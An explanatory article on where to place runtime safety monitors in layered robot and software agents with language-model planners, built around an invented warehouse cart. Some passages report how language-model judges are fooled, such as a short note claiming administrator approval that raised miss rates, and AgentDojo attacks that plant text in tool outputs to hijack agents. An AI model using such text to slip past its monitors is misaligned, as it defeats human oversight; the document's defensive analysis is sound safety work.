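# Where to place runtime safety monitors in layered agents with language-model planners

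## Layered agents, language-model planners and runtime monitors

In robotics and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. Examples include a warehouse robot and a program that reads e-mail and books meetings. Many agents have layers, with a slow part that plans what to do and one or more faster parts that do it. In recent designs the slow part is often a language model, a neural network that produces text and can therefore write a plan in ordinary words. Nobody can yet guarantee that such a plan is safe, so engineers add runtime monitors, components that watch the agent while it works and raise an alarm or step in when something goes wrong.

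Deciding where to place each check is a separate design problem, and it starts from the agent's layers. A monitor that checks the plan before the agent starts has time to examine the whole task, but it has no information about what happens afterwards. One that checks every movement has fresh sensor readings but perhaps only a few milliseconds to use them.

### Why robots have layers

Until the mid-1980s, most researchers built robot control as a chain. A sensing system turned raw readings into a model of the world, a planner turned the model and a goal into a plan, and an execution system ran the plan much as a computer runs a program. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes two problems with this approach. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready, and the robot continued to the next step even when the previous one had an unexpected result.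 Gat calls the symptom "running researcher syndrome" because somebody has to chase the robot and press its emergency stop after a wrong turn. The researcher was in effect the runtime monitor, but was poorly placed to do that job.

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Rodney Brooks (1986) proposed the subsumption architecture, which instead divides control by behaviour. Level 0 keeps the robot from touching anything. Level 1 makes it wander, level 2 sends it towards distant places that look reachable, and level 3 builds a map and plans routes. The levels continue up to level 7, at which the robot reasons about how objects behave and changes its plans accordingly. The builder gets level 0 working, debugs it thoroughly and never alters it again. Each further level is added on top as a new layer of small finite state machines (devices with a fixed list of states and rules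 for moving between them) that exchange messages over wires. A higher layer takes control by replacing a message on its way into a machine in a lower layer or by blocking a message on its way out.

A higher layer can fail to produce output in time without compromising safety, because no replacement message arrives and the lower layers keep producing sensible, less ambitious behaviour.

In subsumption, however, higher layers override lower ones. Gat quotes a critique by Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who experimented with subsumption and found that higher layers interfered so much with the internals of lower ones that a small change to a lower layer forced a redesign of the whole controller. They also found that the lower layer should sometimes override the higher one, as any collision check must. Subsumption's most ambitious robot, Herbert, was built to fetch soda cans from offices, but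 Gat knew of no record of it completing a retrieval without a fault.

By about 1991 three groups, working more or less independently, had arrived at a design that kept plans and put a new layer between the planner and the motors. Gat finds its earliest description in James Firby's 1989 thesis. The layers go by several names:

- The reactive layer (Gat's "controller") runs feedback loops from sensors to motors, such as following a wall or moving while avoiding obstacles. Each pass through a loop must finish within a small fixed time, and the layer keeps almost no memory.
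- The plan-execution layer (the "sequencer") picks which feedback loops run at a given moment and responds when a step fails. It keeps a record of what has happened but does no searching ahead.
- The deliberative layer (the "deliberator") does the slow work, mainly planning. The robot may switch behaviour several times between a question to this layer and the answer.

Gat explains the split between layers by the kind of information each one stores. The bottom layer stores almost none, the middle layer stores memories of the past, and the top layer stores predictions about the future. Safety rules can be divided in a similar way, by the information they require. "Stop if something is right in front" requires only the current sensor reading, while a rule about where a load will end up requires a prediction.

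Gat's chapter does not define "fast" in absolute terms, because the speed needed depends on how quickly the surroundings change; in a slow enough world, a planner could sit in the bottom layer. Bonasso, Firby and colleagues gave typical figures for 3T, a three-layer design they ran on several robots, in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* (1997). Each cycle took on the order of milliseconds in the reactive layer, tenths of a second in the plan-execution layer, and seconds to tens of seconds in the planner. These times were not guaranteed. The team could request that a particular feedback loop run at a particular frequency but could not enforce this, and none of their tasks required it.

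They also used four tests to decide which layer a task belongs in. The first was time. Obstacle avoidance must run in a tight loop, so it goes in the bottom, reactive layer, while path planning must stay out of that layer because everything that depends on its answer would have to wait. The second was bandwidth. Images and sonar readings move in bulk inside the reactive layer and only small signals travel upwards, so tasks that need raw data belong in that layer. The third was what each layer already does well, which puts look-ahead search and resource allocation in the planner. The fourth was how easily people can change the layer. Programmers compile the reactive layer in advance, whereas an operator can edit the rules of the upper two while the robot runs.

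All four tests also apply to safety checks, and they can give conflicting answers. For example, a rule that changes every morning belongs in an upper layer by the last test, but in the bottom layer by the first test if the robot can break it in a fraction of a second.

### Robots with two speeds today

Current robots have the same split, with neural networks in place of most of the hand-written code. Their makers often call the fast part System 1 and the slow part System 2, names familiar from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *Hierarchical Control*, a textbook chapter on artint.info, describes Kahneman's System 1 as fast, automatic and intuitive, and his System 2 as slow, deliberate and based on reasoning.

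The American company Figure builds humanoid robots on this plan. In its *Helix*, System 2 is a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images) with 7 billion parameters, and System 1 is a much smaller network, with 80 million parameters, that moves the upper body. The slower System 2 runs in the background and keeps overwriting a vector in shared memory that encodes what the robot should be doing. The faster System 1 reads the current vector, along with the newest camera images and joint positions, without waiting for an update, so it always acts on a goal that is slightly out of date. Figure allows for this in training by offsetting the two networks' inputs in time to match the delay on the real robot.

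Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the next version, which extends System 1 to the whole body and adds a System 0 beneath it for balance and contact. System 0 is a network of 10 million parameters that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-engineered C++. This change makes it harder to place a monitor. In the older designs the fastest layer was mostly code that a person could read, but now it is a trained network too and is no longer simple enough to check. A designer who wants a small, checkable safety function has to put it outside all three networks. Figure has since released Helix 2.5, which ran in 30 real homes without any training in them, as 智东西 reported in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

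NVIDIA's GR00T models have the same two parts. In *GR00T N1* (2025), System 2 is a vision-language model and System 1 is a diffusion transformer, a network that refines random noise into motor commands. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* reports that one full pass through a later version on NVIDIA's robot computer took 125 milliseconds at first and 39.9 milliseconds after engineers lowered the arithmetic precision, with no measurable loss in task success. Each pass produces a batch of actions, so the camera image they are based on is older when the robot reaches the last action than when it began the first.

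| System | Slow layer | Middle layer | Fast layer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3T | seconds to tens of seconds | tenths of a second | milliseconds | Bonasso and colleagues |
| Helix | 110–140 ms (7–9 Hz) | none | 5 ms (200 Hz) | Figure |
| Helix 02 | "slowly", without a figure | 5 ms (200 Hz) | 1 ms (1 kHz) | Figure |
| GR00T N1.7 | 40 ms for both parts together (25 Hz) | none | see slow layer | Jetson AI Lab |

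The slow model in Helix thus runs at about the pace of 3T's middle layer, partly because it doesn't write anything out. A language model that writes a plan of several steps generates the text piece by piece and can easily take seconds, about as long as the 1990s planners took. The slower design has one safety advantage, which is that another program or a person can read the plan before the robot acts on it, whereas a vector in shared memory contains no list of steps to check.

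### The layers of a software agent

An agent that works only on computers has four parts, from top to bottom: the model, an ordinary program that runs around it, the functions that program can run, and the outside systems those functions change, such as a file store, a mail server or a company's accounts. The program sends the model the task and the results so far, and the model returns text. Some of that text is a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for a specific action, such as deleting a file or sending a message. The program picks out the request, runs the matching function and sends the result back to the model, and the cycle starts again.

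The model corresponds to the deliberative planner, the program around it to the plan-execution layer, and the function that carries out the call to the reactive layer. The timing is different, though. A robot keeps rolling while its planner computes, but a program can usually hold a tool call for several seconds without harm, so a natural place for a check is just before the call. A check that finishes after a message has gone out prevents nothing, because sending can't be stopped partway as a robot's motion can.

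### Monitors, guards and fallbacks

A monitor is a component that watches an agent while it runs and outputs a verdict on what it observes. 3T already had simple monitors. Whenever its plan-execution layer switched on a set of feedback loops, it also switched on event monitors, which reported events such as a docking arm coming close enough to its target. The plan-execution layer, not the monitors, decided how to respond.

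A guard is a monitor that can block, change or replace an action. Gat describes one in Alfred, a cylindrical robot that competed in a robot contest in 1993. The guard was a short rule in the reactive layer that ran continuously during the contest. After a forward collision, the robot backed up slowly for a few seconds, and after a collision in reverse, it stopped for a few seconds. It also stopped for a nearby obstacle and slowed down for one further away. When the path was clear, the robot sped up gradually. Alfred's sonar sometimes missed a surface, so the rule deliberately slowed the robot as soon as it detected any obstacle but let it speed up again only after several clear readings in a row. This limited the damage a single false "clear" reading could cause.

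Stopping and backing up were Alfred's fallbacks. A fallback is a simple, trusted behaviour that takes over when a guard intervenes.

Gat would have preferred to put the collision response one layer higher, in the sequencer. But the robot, Alfred, detected collisions from the current in its motors, and by then the drive mechanism was already under strain. Stopping alone would not have relieved the strain, because the motor controller would have worked to hold the wheels still. Alfred had to back away quickly, so Gat put the response in the reactive layer, even though it did not quite belong there under the architecture's rules.

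The Simplex architecture is the basic pattern for combining these parts. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a safety monitor that switches to the safe controller when the system nears a state from which that controller could no longer recover it. In the terms above, the safety monitor is a guard and the safe controller is its fallback. Engineers first used Simplex to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines. Nesti and colleagues use it for neural networks, which they treat as untrustworthy by definition, partly because the software and chips that run them are designed for good average speed, so a single answer can arrive very late. They put the network in one isolated part of a computer and the monitor, safe controller,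 sensing and motor commands in another, and tested this arrangement on an inverted pendulum and a small rover. The system also switches to the safe controller if the network misses its deadline. Most of the safety argument can then rest on the monitor and the safe controller, provided that both are simple enough to examine.

### The placement problem

Simplex does not specify how much information the monitor can use. A check in the reactive layer has only the current readings and a few milliseconds, so it can detect something half a metre ahead but not that the drum on board contains solvent. A slower check, perhaps a second language model, can use the plan, the contents of the load and the text of a notice, but it may reach the correct verdict too late to prevent harm. The placement problem is to find, for each hazard, a layer in which a check has both enough information and enough time.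 If no such layer exists, the designer has to change the agent until one does.

The example throughout is an invented warehouse cart that moves at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 1.5 m/s². Its reactive layer runs a control loop every 20 milliseconds (50 Hz), in which time the cart covers 3 centimetres. Its plans come from a language model that takes 3 seconds to answer. At full speed the cart covers 4.5 metres in that time, but its clear view at the corners between the racks is only 2 metres.

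The cart's job involves four hazards. First, a person may step out from behind a rack. Recognising this takes only a sensor and a quick reaction, not understanding. Second, a notice may close one zone of the warehouse. The closed floor can look like any other floor to the cart's sensors, so recognising the hazard requires understanding the notice. Third, the cart may carry solvent on a route past a welding station. The load and the route are each ordinary, so checking either one alone will find nothing wrong. Fourth, the cart can ask the building's software to unlock a door. This request involves no motion, and braking the cart does not help once the door is open to whoever is standing outside.

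## Listing the hazards and deciding which rules a guard can enforce

To place the cart's guards, the designer first turns each hazard into a rule. For each rule, they note the facts a guard would need to check it, the layer where those facts exist, and whether anyone could reverse the action after a mistake. Some rules will be impossible for a guard to enforce in any layer, and the designer has to reword them before going further.

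### From hazards to rules

Safety engineers in aviation derive such rules with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for harm caused by interactions between parts as well as by the failure of a single part. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt it to software agents, using the example of an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar and e-mails the people concerned. They list everyone affected, what each person values, and the loss that corresponds to each value. The losses include a leak of private data, because the user values privacy, and a delay in telling colleagues about a change, because they value prompt news. From each loss they work back to the behaviour that would cause it and write a rule that a program can check. One rule forbids any e-mail containing data that is private from its recipient. Another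 requires one e-mail to every attendee directly after each change to an event. Doshi and colleagues have so far checked the approach only on a formal model of the agent.

For the question of reversal, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the tool calls of software agents into five classes:

- R0: nothing outside the agent changes.
- R1: the agent can restore the earlier state exactly.
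- R2: a further action, such as a refund, leads to an acceptable equivalent at a known and limited cost.
- R3: recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. Changes to access rights and to the physical world belong here.
- R4: nothing can recall the effect or make up for it, as with a disclosed secret.

The earlier state can be restored exactly only if a full record of it exists, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Even then, an undo can do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file to remove an agent's edit, they also erased a colleague's later edit in all eight trials. The classes are also partly a matter of judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with AI help, 75 of the new ratings matched the original and 67 were stricter.

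Whether an action can be reversed affects how early it must be checked. *MemTX* (2026), a design for agent memory, makes an irreversible call wait until the agent has settled the belief behind it (for example, that a customer qualifies for a refund) and lets reversible calls through without a check. *Revisable by Design* (2026) adds that an agent can always discard its own reasoning, because it is only data. Rejecting a plan before the agent starts acting on it therefore loses only the time spent planning.

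### Rules that a guard can enforce by stopping the agent

A rule is a safety property if every violation becomes evident at a definite moment and nothing afterward can undo it. "Never enter zone B" is a safety property because the cart breaks it as soon as it crosses the line. "Return to the charger eventually" doesn't qualify, since however long the cart has stayed away, it might still return.

Fred Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor whose only power is to stop a program can enforce only safety properties. The monitor observes a single run, so it must be possible to tell whether that run breaks the rule without comparing it to other possible runs. The monitor can't see future steps, so it must stop a run that has broken the rule so far, even if later steps might have corrected the violation, because the run could end at that point. And the monitor must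 reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property.

Schneider's simplest example is the rule that a program may send no messages after it has read a file. The guard has two states, "no file read" and "file read". The first file read moves it to the second state, which has no transition for sending, so the guard stops the program if it tries to send a message. This works only if the guard's definition of "send" covers every way the program can send. Likewise, a rule about the cart's motion has to cover every command that can turn the wheels.

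However, a guard can't make a program act by stopping it. Schneider shows that once a seller has taken a payment, a guard can block everything except delivering the service, but it can't guarantee delivery, because the seller can stop without delivering. The second calendar rule has the same limit. A guard can block every other call until the e-mails have gone out, but it can't ensure that anyone writes them.

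A guard can't enforce every safety property. "Nobody waits more than 30 seconds for the lift" is a safety property, since a violation can be detected as soon as someone has waited too long, but a guard can't prevent the violation by halting the program, because time keeps passing. Physical agents often face this problem. A person can walk into a parked cart, so no guard on the cart can enforce "never touch a person". The designer has to restate the rule in terms of what the cart controls, as "never drive towards an obstacle that is within stopping distance".

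Under Schneider's result, several guards that each enforce their own rule together enforce all of the rules, so a designer can divide a long safety policy among the layers. If all the events that matter to a rule occur in one component, Schneider recommends placing the guard there, because enforcement then depends on trusting only that component and less information has to pass between components.

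### Holding actions back

A guard that can do more than stop the agent can enforce more rules. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, monitors that can suppress an action and insert it again later. Such a monitor holds back the program's actions while letting the program run as if they had succeeded. It releases them once the sequence is acceptable, much as a database commits a transaction.

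With this technique, a monitor can enforce any renewal property if it can tell whether the run so far is acceptable and if doing nothing is also acceptable. A renewal property is a rule under which an endless run is acceptable exactly when it is acceptable at infinitely many points along the way. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is a renewal property but not a safety property, because the confirmation might still arrive after an unconfirmed payment. The edit automaton holds each payment until the confirmation appears and then releases both, so no money moves without a confirmation.

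Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that this stops working when a guard has to decide on each action before it takes effect and can't undo it afterward. Suppose the agent proposes a payment. If the guard allows it, the confirmation may never come, and the money is already gone. If the guard blocks it, it may have refused a legitimate payment that the agent would have confirmed in the next step. Replacing the payment with another action fails too, because either the replacement also pays or the legitimate payment doesn't go out.

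The deciding question is whether the action can wait, although Ray blames the irreversibility of the payment. An e-mail is irreversible once sent, but it can sit in an outbox for ten minutes first. It cannot wait if the agent needs the reply to continue, a limit that Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge. Similarly, if the confirmation is a receipt from the payee and the guard holds the payment, the payee never sends the receipt that would release it. A cart's movements cannot wait either, because delaying a turn by ten seconds changes where the cart goes.

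The usual repair is to reword the rule so that it refers only to the past. For example, "Never pay unless the customer has already confirmed this payment" is a safety property. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) builds a guard for tool calls around rules of this kind. The guard can check whether something held at the previous relevant event, whether it ever happened, and whether it has held continuously since some earlier event. It takes its evidence from the shop's database and a log of earlier events, so the agent can't satisfy the rule by writing that the customer agreed. If confirmation can come only after payment, a designer can forbid a second payment while the first is unconfirmed, which limits the loss to one payment.

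### Exact facts and judged facts

The rules so far assume that the guard can tell what is happening. Ray uses an assistant that sends e-mail and transfers money to separate the cases in which it can from those in which it can't. The assistant has three policies:

- P1: never e-mail personal information to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
- P2: never transfer more than a fixed sum to any one recipient in a day.
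- P3: after the user revokes access, send nothing further.

For P2, the guard keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and blocks a transfer of *v* if the total plus *v* would exceed the cap. For P3, it keeps a single yes-or-no flag. Both checks are exact if a trusted clock supplies the date. P1 depends on whether a text contains personal information, which only a fallible judge, such as a language model, can assess.

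Ray's first theorem covers the exact case. It requires a guard to be sound, meaning that no violation ever gets through, and transparent, meaning that the guard never alters a run that obeys the policy. Given correct answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions about each action, a guard can be both if and only if the policy is a safety property and a machine with a fixed set of rules, some stored values and some counters can recognise the acceptable histories. (The theorem excludes policies that no run could obey.)

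For one direction, we can build a guard that runs the machine alongside the agent and blocks any action that would put the machine into a bad state. For the other direction, suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden run that, after any finite number of steps, could still continue into a permitted run. At each step, the guard has the same history as in a permitted run, so transparency requires it to allow the next action. The guard therefore allows the whole forbidden run, so it is not sound.

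The language used to write rules also affects whether a program can check if a rule set would ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can decide this in general if rules may use two counters that go down as well as up. A program can decide it for spending caps, revocation and "log in first" rules, with counters that only go up.

Misleading text can change how a language model judges a fact. Ray appended a 16-token note to each of 35 attack goals, stating that an administrator had already approved the action, and had 11 language-model judges score the goals again. The share of missed attacks rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the judges. The note would not affect P2 or P3, because they rely on exact running totals, which don't depend on wording.

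### Misses and false alarms

A judge usually gives a score, and the guard blocks every action that scores above some threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate, the share of dangerous actions let through, and raises the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions stopped. How good the best compromise can be depends on the information available to the guard. For any observation *i*, the likelihood ratio is

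L(*i*) = P(*i* | dangerous) / P(*i* | harmless).

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule blocks when L(*i*) is above a cut-off and, if necessary, decides at random when L(*i*) equals the cut-off. For each miss rate, this rule gives the lowest possible false-alarm rate, and these pairs of rates form a frontier. No prompt or combination of judges using the same information can get below it.

A guard in the reactive layer can detect that the cart is approaching the welding station, but not whether it is carrying solvent. In an example with invented numbers, every dangerous trip passes the station, and so do 30% of harmless trips. To catch every dangerous trip, the guard must stop the cart every time it approaches the station, which gives a false-alarm rate of 30%. If it stops the cart on a random half of those trips, it misses half of the dangerous trips and still stops 15% of the harmless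 ones. In general, the false-alarm rate is 0.3 × (1 − miss rate), and no change to the guard's code will improve this tradeoff. A guard that also has an accurate cargo list can bring both rates to zero.

Ray proves the general result that if one body of information contains everything in another, the first has a frontier at least as good at every miss rate. But moving a guard to another layer seldom only adds information. A guard moved up to the planner gains the cargo list and loses the fresh distance readings, so it may become better at one hazard and worse at another. Sending a single fact down to a guard in a lower layer, such as "flammable load on board", only adds information, so the theorem applies.

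It applies only to the best possible use of the information, though, and a particular judge may use it poorly. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls. The two calls in each pair were identical, and so was the text of the instruction behind them, but one instruction came from the user and the other from untrusted tool output. A judge that saw only the call would have to guess, and would rank the unauthorised one as riskier half of the time. When the source was included, and ties were counted as half, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked 96.7% of the pairs correctly, one with 3 billion ranked 56.1% correctly, and one with half a billion ranked 50% correctly, which is no better than guessing.

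Small miss rates also add up over many steps. Suppose each of *H* steps is dangerous with probability *q*, and the guard independently misses each dangerous step with probability β. The chance of at least one miss is then 1 − (1 − *q*β)^*H*. With β = 5% and 20 steps, this chance is about 10% if one step in ten is dangerous and 64% if all of them are, as they might be under a persistent attack.

Setting a threshold for a low miss rate requires examples of dangerous actions. The method Ray uses needs at least 19 to target a 5% miss rate on a single action; with fewer, it can only block everything. This happened to all 23 judges that Ray calibrated on 132 task descriptions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant text in tool outputs to hijack an agent. At a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless tasks. This poor result is partly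 because the judges received only the task descriptions, without the history that would have shown where each instruction came from.

### What the agent does after a block

All of these rates are based on the assumption that the guard doesn't affect which actions come next, but in practice an agent whose call is refused tries something else. Ray constructs two agents that behave identically without a guard and get identical scores from the judge. In both, the first proposal is dangerous, say, half of the time, and the score doesn't show when. To rule out harm, the guard has to block that proposal every time. The first agent then gives up or continues harmlessly. The second makes another proposal that is dangerous half of the time, so the guard must block that one too. On average, the guard therefore stops twice as many harmless actions with the second agent as with the first. Recordings made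 without the guard are the same for both agents, so analyzing them cannot reveal this difference. Waghmare and Sufi, who replayed 2,158 recorded runs to count how often their own guard would pause an agent, note that a real refusal might have changed the rest of the run.

Ray therefore also ran an agent with the guard on. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter model, ran 949 AgentDojo episodes under each of three conditions.

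| Guard | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, high threshold | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, lower threshold | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The strict guard stopped most attacks because it blocked most actions, harmful or not. On the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a guard, it cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The drop from 45 to 30 under the lenient guard could be due to chance.

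Ray then repeated 389 of the episodes and compared the outcome of each with the guard on and off. With the strict guard, 34 attacks succeeded only when the guard was off and 5 only when it was on. With the lenient guard, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with the guard on as proof that blocking leads the agent into new failures, but the evidence is weaker than that. On the same episodes with no guard, the number of successful attacks fell from 45 in the first run to 38 in the repeat, so some of the differences must be ordinary variation between runs. Running the unguarded condition twice and comparing the results episode by episode would show how much.

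Other work strongly suggests that refusals change agents' behaviour. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a guard, DynaGuard, that blocked 50 calls in a row from one agent. Its language-model judge received the calls that had gone through but not the ones it had blocked, so it kept giving the same explanation and the agent often repeated the same call. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and added a hint. The more detailed refusal raised the number of actions that agents corrected from 34 to 48 and improved task success for four of five models, though not for the largest.

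A guard benefits from a record of its own refusals. In a two-step model that Ray solved exactly, a blocked agent gets a second try. The second proposal gets the same score in every case, but it is dangerous 60% of the time if the first looked suspicious and 2% of the time if the first looked innocent. With the risk of harm held to 5% per episode, a guard that kept a record of the first step stopped an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per episode. A guard that used only the current score and the step number stopped 0.86, and a guard with a single fixed threshold stopped 1.14. This is a reason to put judged checks in or above the plan-execution layer, which already keeps a record of past events, and to leave the reactive layer with rules that need no memory.

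### The cart's hazard table

The table lists the cart's four hazards, starting with the one that needs the fewest facts. It leaves out time limits, which belong to the next step.

| Hazard | Rule | Facts needed | Where they exist | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person steps out | Never drive towards an obstacle within stopping distance | Distance and speed (exact, apart from sensor error) | Reactive layer | The cart can stop, but nobody can undo an injury |
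| Closed zone | Never enter a zone that a notice has closed | Meaning of the notice (judged); position of the cart (exact) | Planner for the notice, reactive layer for the position | Usually, by backing out |
| Solvent near welding | Never take a flammable load past the welding station | Load, route and site of the welding (exact if the records are right) | Planner and warehouse records | Yes, until something ignites |
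| Door | Never request an unlock without a recorded approval from authorised staff | Who approved this request (exact if the record is trusted) | Program that sends the request | Only if nobody has come in |

No single layer has all the facts needed to enforce the closed-zone rule, but the designer can split the rule between layers. A language model reads the notice once and marks the zone on the cart's map, and from then on the reactive layer compares the cart's position with the boundary. Misjudgement is possible only when the model reads the notice. The designer can split the solvent rule in the same way if someone records the contents when loading the cart and the system passes the record down as a flag.

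The approval for the door must come from a record the planner cannot write to. A planner that reads "staff have approved the east door" on a sheet of paper may well repeat it as fact, and a judge that reads the planner's text could repeat the mistake. The check has to finish before the request goes out, because locking the door again may come too late.

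## Working out how much time and information each layer has

A safety monitor with complete information still fails if it acts too late. For each layer, the designer therefore works out how long a monitor there would take to act, how much time there is before the hazard causes harm, and how much of the sensor data the monitor would receive.

### The reaction-time budget

Reaction time runs from the moment the sensors could pick up a hazard to the moment the intervention takes effect. It has five parts, and the designer adds up the longest value of each:

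- Sensing is the wait for the next reading plus the time needed to take it.
- Transport moves the reading to the processor and the command to the motors.
- Computation turns the reading into a verdict.
- Decision is any further wait that the rule itself requires, such as a second reading to confirm the first.
- Actuation is the time before the brakes grip.

The cart's reactive layer reads its scanner every 20 milliseconds, so a person who steps out just after a reading goes unnoticed for up to 20 milliseconds. If data transport and computation take 5 milliseconds each, the guard acts on a single reading, and the brakes need 20 milliseconds to grip, the total delay is up to 50 milliseconds. Waiting for three bad readings in a row to avoid false alarms would add 40 milliseconds, in which the cart covers 6 centimetres.

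Actuation time can depend on the machine's state when a command arrives. In *DrivingBench* (2026), a test in which vision-language models drove a real Toyota Corolla, the power steering turned the wheels only once the car was rolling. The steering took a median of 4.0 s to complete 90% of a change when the car started from rest, compared with 1.9 s when it was already moving. A guard that stops such a car therefore also slows its next turn, so the designer has to measure actuation time from the state in which each fallback will start.

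### Stopping distance

During the reaction time *T*, the cart keeps its speed *v* and covers a distance *vT*. It then brakes at a constant rate *b*. Braking takes *v*/*b* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/(2*b*). The stopping distance is therefore

*d* = *vT* + *v*²/(2*b*).

At 1.5 m/s, with brakes that slow the cart by 1.5 m/s every second, the braking part is always 0.75 m.

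| Reaction time | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (rule in the reactive layer) | 0.08 m | 0.75 m | 0.83 m |
| 0.6 s (small vision model) | 0.90 m | 0.75 m | 1.65 m |
| 3 s (language-model planner) | 4.50 m | 0.75 m | 5.25 m |

The cart has 2 m of clear view at the corners, so *d* is 2 m and *T* = (2 − 0.75)/1.5 = 0.83 s. Any guard against a person stepping out must act within that time. The vision model is just fast enough, stopping the cart with 35 cm to spare. The planner is too slow, and better brakes wouldn't help, because the cart would travel 4.5 m before braking began.

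A slower cart could wait longer. Solving the same equation for speed, with *D* as the length of clear view, gives

*v* = √(*b*²*T*² + 2*bD*) − *bT*.

With a 3 s check and 2 m of view, the cart can travel at no more than 0.62 m/s if it is to stop within the distance it can see. At that speed, it would roll 1.87 m while waiting for the result and brake in the last 0.13 m. It would also take 2.4 times as long to cover the same ground, which may be acceptable at a few corners but not for a whole shift.

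*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) does the calculation in seconds instead of metres. It requires a warning to arrive at least one reaction time, one full braking time and a safety margin before the unsafe event. This is stricter than the distance formula. At full speed the cart would reach a person 2 m away in 1.33 s, and subtracting the 1 s of braking leaves 0.33 s for the reaction, even with no safety margin. The distance formula leaves 0.83 s because a braking cart covers less ground than one at full speed. The paper also sets an earliest time for a warning to count, since otherwise a model could score well by raising the alarm long before anything happened.

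### What the machine-safety standard adds

The distance formula assumes that the person steps out and then stands still. The international standard for positioning safeguards, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), also allows for a person who keeps walking. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula for a moving machine and a person who may come from any direction:

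*S* = *K* × *T* + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *S*<sub>M</sub> + *Z*.

*S* is the distance at which the safeguard must detect the person. *K* is the person's speed, 1.6 m/s for walking. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, uses the same speed for sensors that watch a three-dimensional zone. *T* is longer here than in the cart's budget because it includes the time the machine takes to stop. *S*<sub>M</sub> is the machine's own travel, including any ground it gains by accelerating before the safeguard reacts. *D*<sub>DS</sub> adds the distance a body part can get past the sensor before triggering it, and *Z* adds a margin for factors such as measurement error and fading brakes.

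With the 0.05 s guard, the cart takes 1.05 s to stop. A person walks 1.68 m in that time and the cart travels 0.83 m, so they need about 2.5 m between them before any supplements. The corners allow only 2 m. Even with its fastest guard, the cart would have to slow to about 1.25 m/s there, or the warehouse would have to improve the view around the corners.

The result is worse for a slow check. A person walks 4.8 m in 3 s, so no speed is low enough to satisfy the formula at these corners. Slowing to 0.62 m/s leaves enough time for the planner's verdict only if the person stands still. The 0.83 s limit is likewise an upper bound, so a guard that cannot meet it will also be too slow when the person keeps walking.

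The standard covers only people aged 14 and over, and it leaves out those who run, jump or fall. A separate standard for the specific type of machine takes precedence if one exists.

### Why the slowest answer matters

ISO defines response time as a maximum, and Pilz states that a measured overall response time should be the highest of ten results. An average would hide the dangerously slow cases. Suppose a check takes 0.5 s in 99 cases out of 100 and 5 s in the other. The average of 0.545 s gives a stopping distance of 1.57 m, but in the slow case the cart rolls 7.5 m before it starts to brake.

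Published timings for language models are mostly averages. In *LISN* (2025), a robot that follows spoken or written instructions about how to move among people, the fast controller averaged 5 milliseconds over 100 runs. Three designs for the slow layer averaged between 1.8 and 9.1 seconds over ten runs each. These figures show that the two have to run in separate loops, but averages can't support a safety argument.

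A model that answers in time on average can still answer late, as the timings in *IntentNav* (2026) show. Its robot, which searches for objects, calls a vision-language model when it is half a metre from its next waypoint. At its average speed of 0.27 m/s, the robot gets there in 1.85 s. A full decision takes 1.40 s on average, with a standard deviation of 0.18 s, so the answer typically arrives first. But the robot's speed has a standard deviation of 0.19 m/s, and at one standard deviation above average (0.46 m/s) it reaches the waypoint in 1.09 s, before an average decision is finished. The timings also leave out the first call after start-up, and they change with the computer's temperature and power setting. These delays matter little to a robot that can wait at its waypoint, but a late answer from a guard can cause a collision.

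The standard's ten measurements are enough for brakes and relays, which take about the same time on every trial, but too few for a language model. If one answer in 20 is very slow, ten measurements will include no slow answers 60% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the slowest 1% of answers, the designer needs about 300 measurements, taken under the load and temperature of normal operation.

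Even 300 measurements don't give a true maximum, since a model may write a longer answer tomorrow or a network may stall. The usual remedy is a timeout: the guard waits for a fixed time and starts the fallback if no verdict has arrived, as Nesti and colleagues do when their neural network misses its deadline. The timeout then sets the latency bound, the longest delay the safety argument assumes, however long the model takes. But every late answer about a harmless scene causes a false alarm. If 5% of answers are late, the cart stops unnecessarily at about one check in 20.

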